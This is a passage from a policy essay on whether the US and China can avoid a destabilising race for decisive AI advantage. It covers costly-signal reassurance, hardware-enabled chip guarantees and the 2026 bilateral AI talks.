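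Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic warns that AI could replace them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in slowing Chinese AI companies, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits. Waltz's claim that unbalanced power is dangerous whoever holds it does not refute the argument, because some holders could still be much worse than others. Still, preferring American to Chinese dominance is a good reason to race only if one of the two countries has to dominate. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could prevent either from dominating, and Hendrycks and colleagues think threats could.

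Aschenbrenner's case against an agreement is also realist. He argues that the arms control treaties of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is enough for decisive superiority, a government could gain it by secretly breaking a treaty, and he calls hopes for such a treaty "fanciful". Waltz's account of self-help supports him, since a state that holds back has nobody to appeal to if its rival does not.

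He is less convincing when he cites the control of nuclear weapons as proof that American leadership works. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after Moscow had built thousands of warheads. Soviet diplomats helped draft it, and two rivals who could destroy each other made it work.

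Amodei and Aschenbrenner also both promise to share the benefits of AI. This could win over many countries that have no hope of leading in AI, but it may do less to reassure Beijing, because Amodei also wants AI to help people resist autocracies from within. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia, that no dictator could block. Chinese dissidents might welcome that, but China's government would see it as a plan for regime change. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference offers Beijing more, if Beijing can believe it. Years of friendly assurances about NATO did not convince Yeltsin, even though he had far less to fear than Beijing would.

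### Signals that an aggressive leader would also send

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy their independence, which they call trampling. They see two main obstacles. The first is that a penalty that restrains a government today might be trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that a government's aims can change because new leaders take over or because power tempts the current ones. A rival that trusts the United States now may therefore still doubt what it will do later, which is essentially Waltz's point about future restraint.

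The prospect of a decisive advantage can reverse the usual logic of costly signals. Suppose the leader would lose 20 from a preventive attack, and trampling the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to prevent the attack. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because it would both avoid the attack and be able to trample the rival later. The rival therefore can't tell from a large sacrifice now which kind of leader it faces.

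A penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its promise is more useful because it changes what an aggressive leader wants to do. But in this example the penalty would have to be at least 100, the whole value of trampling the rival. The table compares the main kinds of reassurance.

| Measure | How it should reassure | With a very large lead |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise ("tying hands") | Breaking it damages the leader's reputation | Weak, because others may be unable to punish the leader |
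| Payment now ("sunk cost") | The leader gives something up at once | Fails, because an aggressive leader would pay too |
| Payments later ("installment costs") | The leader keeps paying whatever it does | Fails for the same reason |
| Deposit ("reducible cost") | The leader loses it by breaking the promise | Works only if it is large enough and the leader cannot seize it |
| "Foreclosure guarantee" | The leader becomes unable to trample others | Works if others can verify it, which is very hard |

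For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop using the rules that let it tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret weapons, at least for weapons developed with AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. That requirement would need to cover attacks by machines, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. An earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some of these measures could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons would be a sign that such weapons were coming.

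Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would give the United States less control over whether it could attack first. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that cut the power to its own military data centres if it struck first. But an aggressive government might fool the sensors that detect an attack, take back the chips or secretly build weapons without these limits. Patell and Guest think the US government is very unlikely to accept these ideas today.

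They conclude that a credible promise is difficult to make if everyone is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and much easier if rivals are uncertain. In the earlier calculation, lowering *t* from 70 to 50 percent reduces *d* × *t* from 0.63 to 0.45, which is enough to prevent the attack. Reassurance can therefore be partial, and it can be temporary if the lead is temporary. But this helps least when the lead is both certain and permanent, which is the case that should worry weaker states most.

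### Chips that could preserve a balance

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building limits into AI chips. A tamper-resistant processor on each chip could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block forbidden work. Two groups of countries that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

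Governments could use such chips to give one another either of two guarantees. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leader would keep its lead but give up technology that threatened others, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel their nuclear deterrents. With a balance-of-power guarantee, governments would limit the lead itself. They could cap the computing power used to train a model, share their best models, or give each side a veto by making its chips need licences from the other side to keep running.

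Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer a sovereignty guarantee and followers to prefer a balance. They also explain why a follower might insist on the balance early. If it accepts a promise about the weapons foreseeable now, it may be far behind and have little left to bargain with by the time someone invents a new one. Waltz's argument supports the follower's preference, because a veto would still work after a change of government in Washington and the follower would not have to trust every future president.

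The United States has far more AI chips than China, so it would lose much of its advantage under a cap low enough to make the two countries equal. A cap would also not stop either country from finding better algorithms. Small-scale cheating would be hard to detect. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a single compromised chip. One could be enough to copy a powerful model and take it outside the system. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

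### American and Chinese talks in autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to discuss much less ambitious measures. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control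 of military SI* (2026).

Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either government would do with a decisive lead. The incident channel could be more useful. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that suspected sabotage could use the channel to ask before it retaliated.

Nothing announced so far would limit how large a lead the United States or China could gain. In November Washington was still tightening its controls on chips and computing power. Human control of military decisions would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but it would not protect either country if the other's leader chose to use a decisive advantage.
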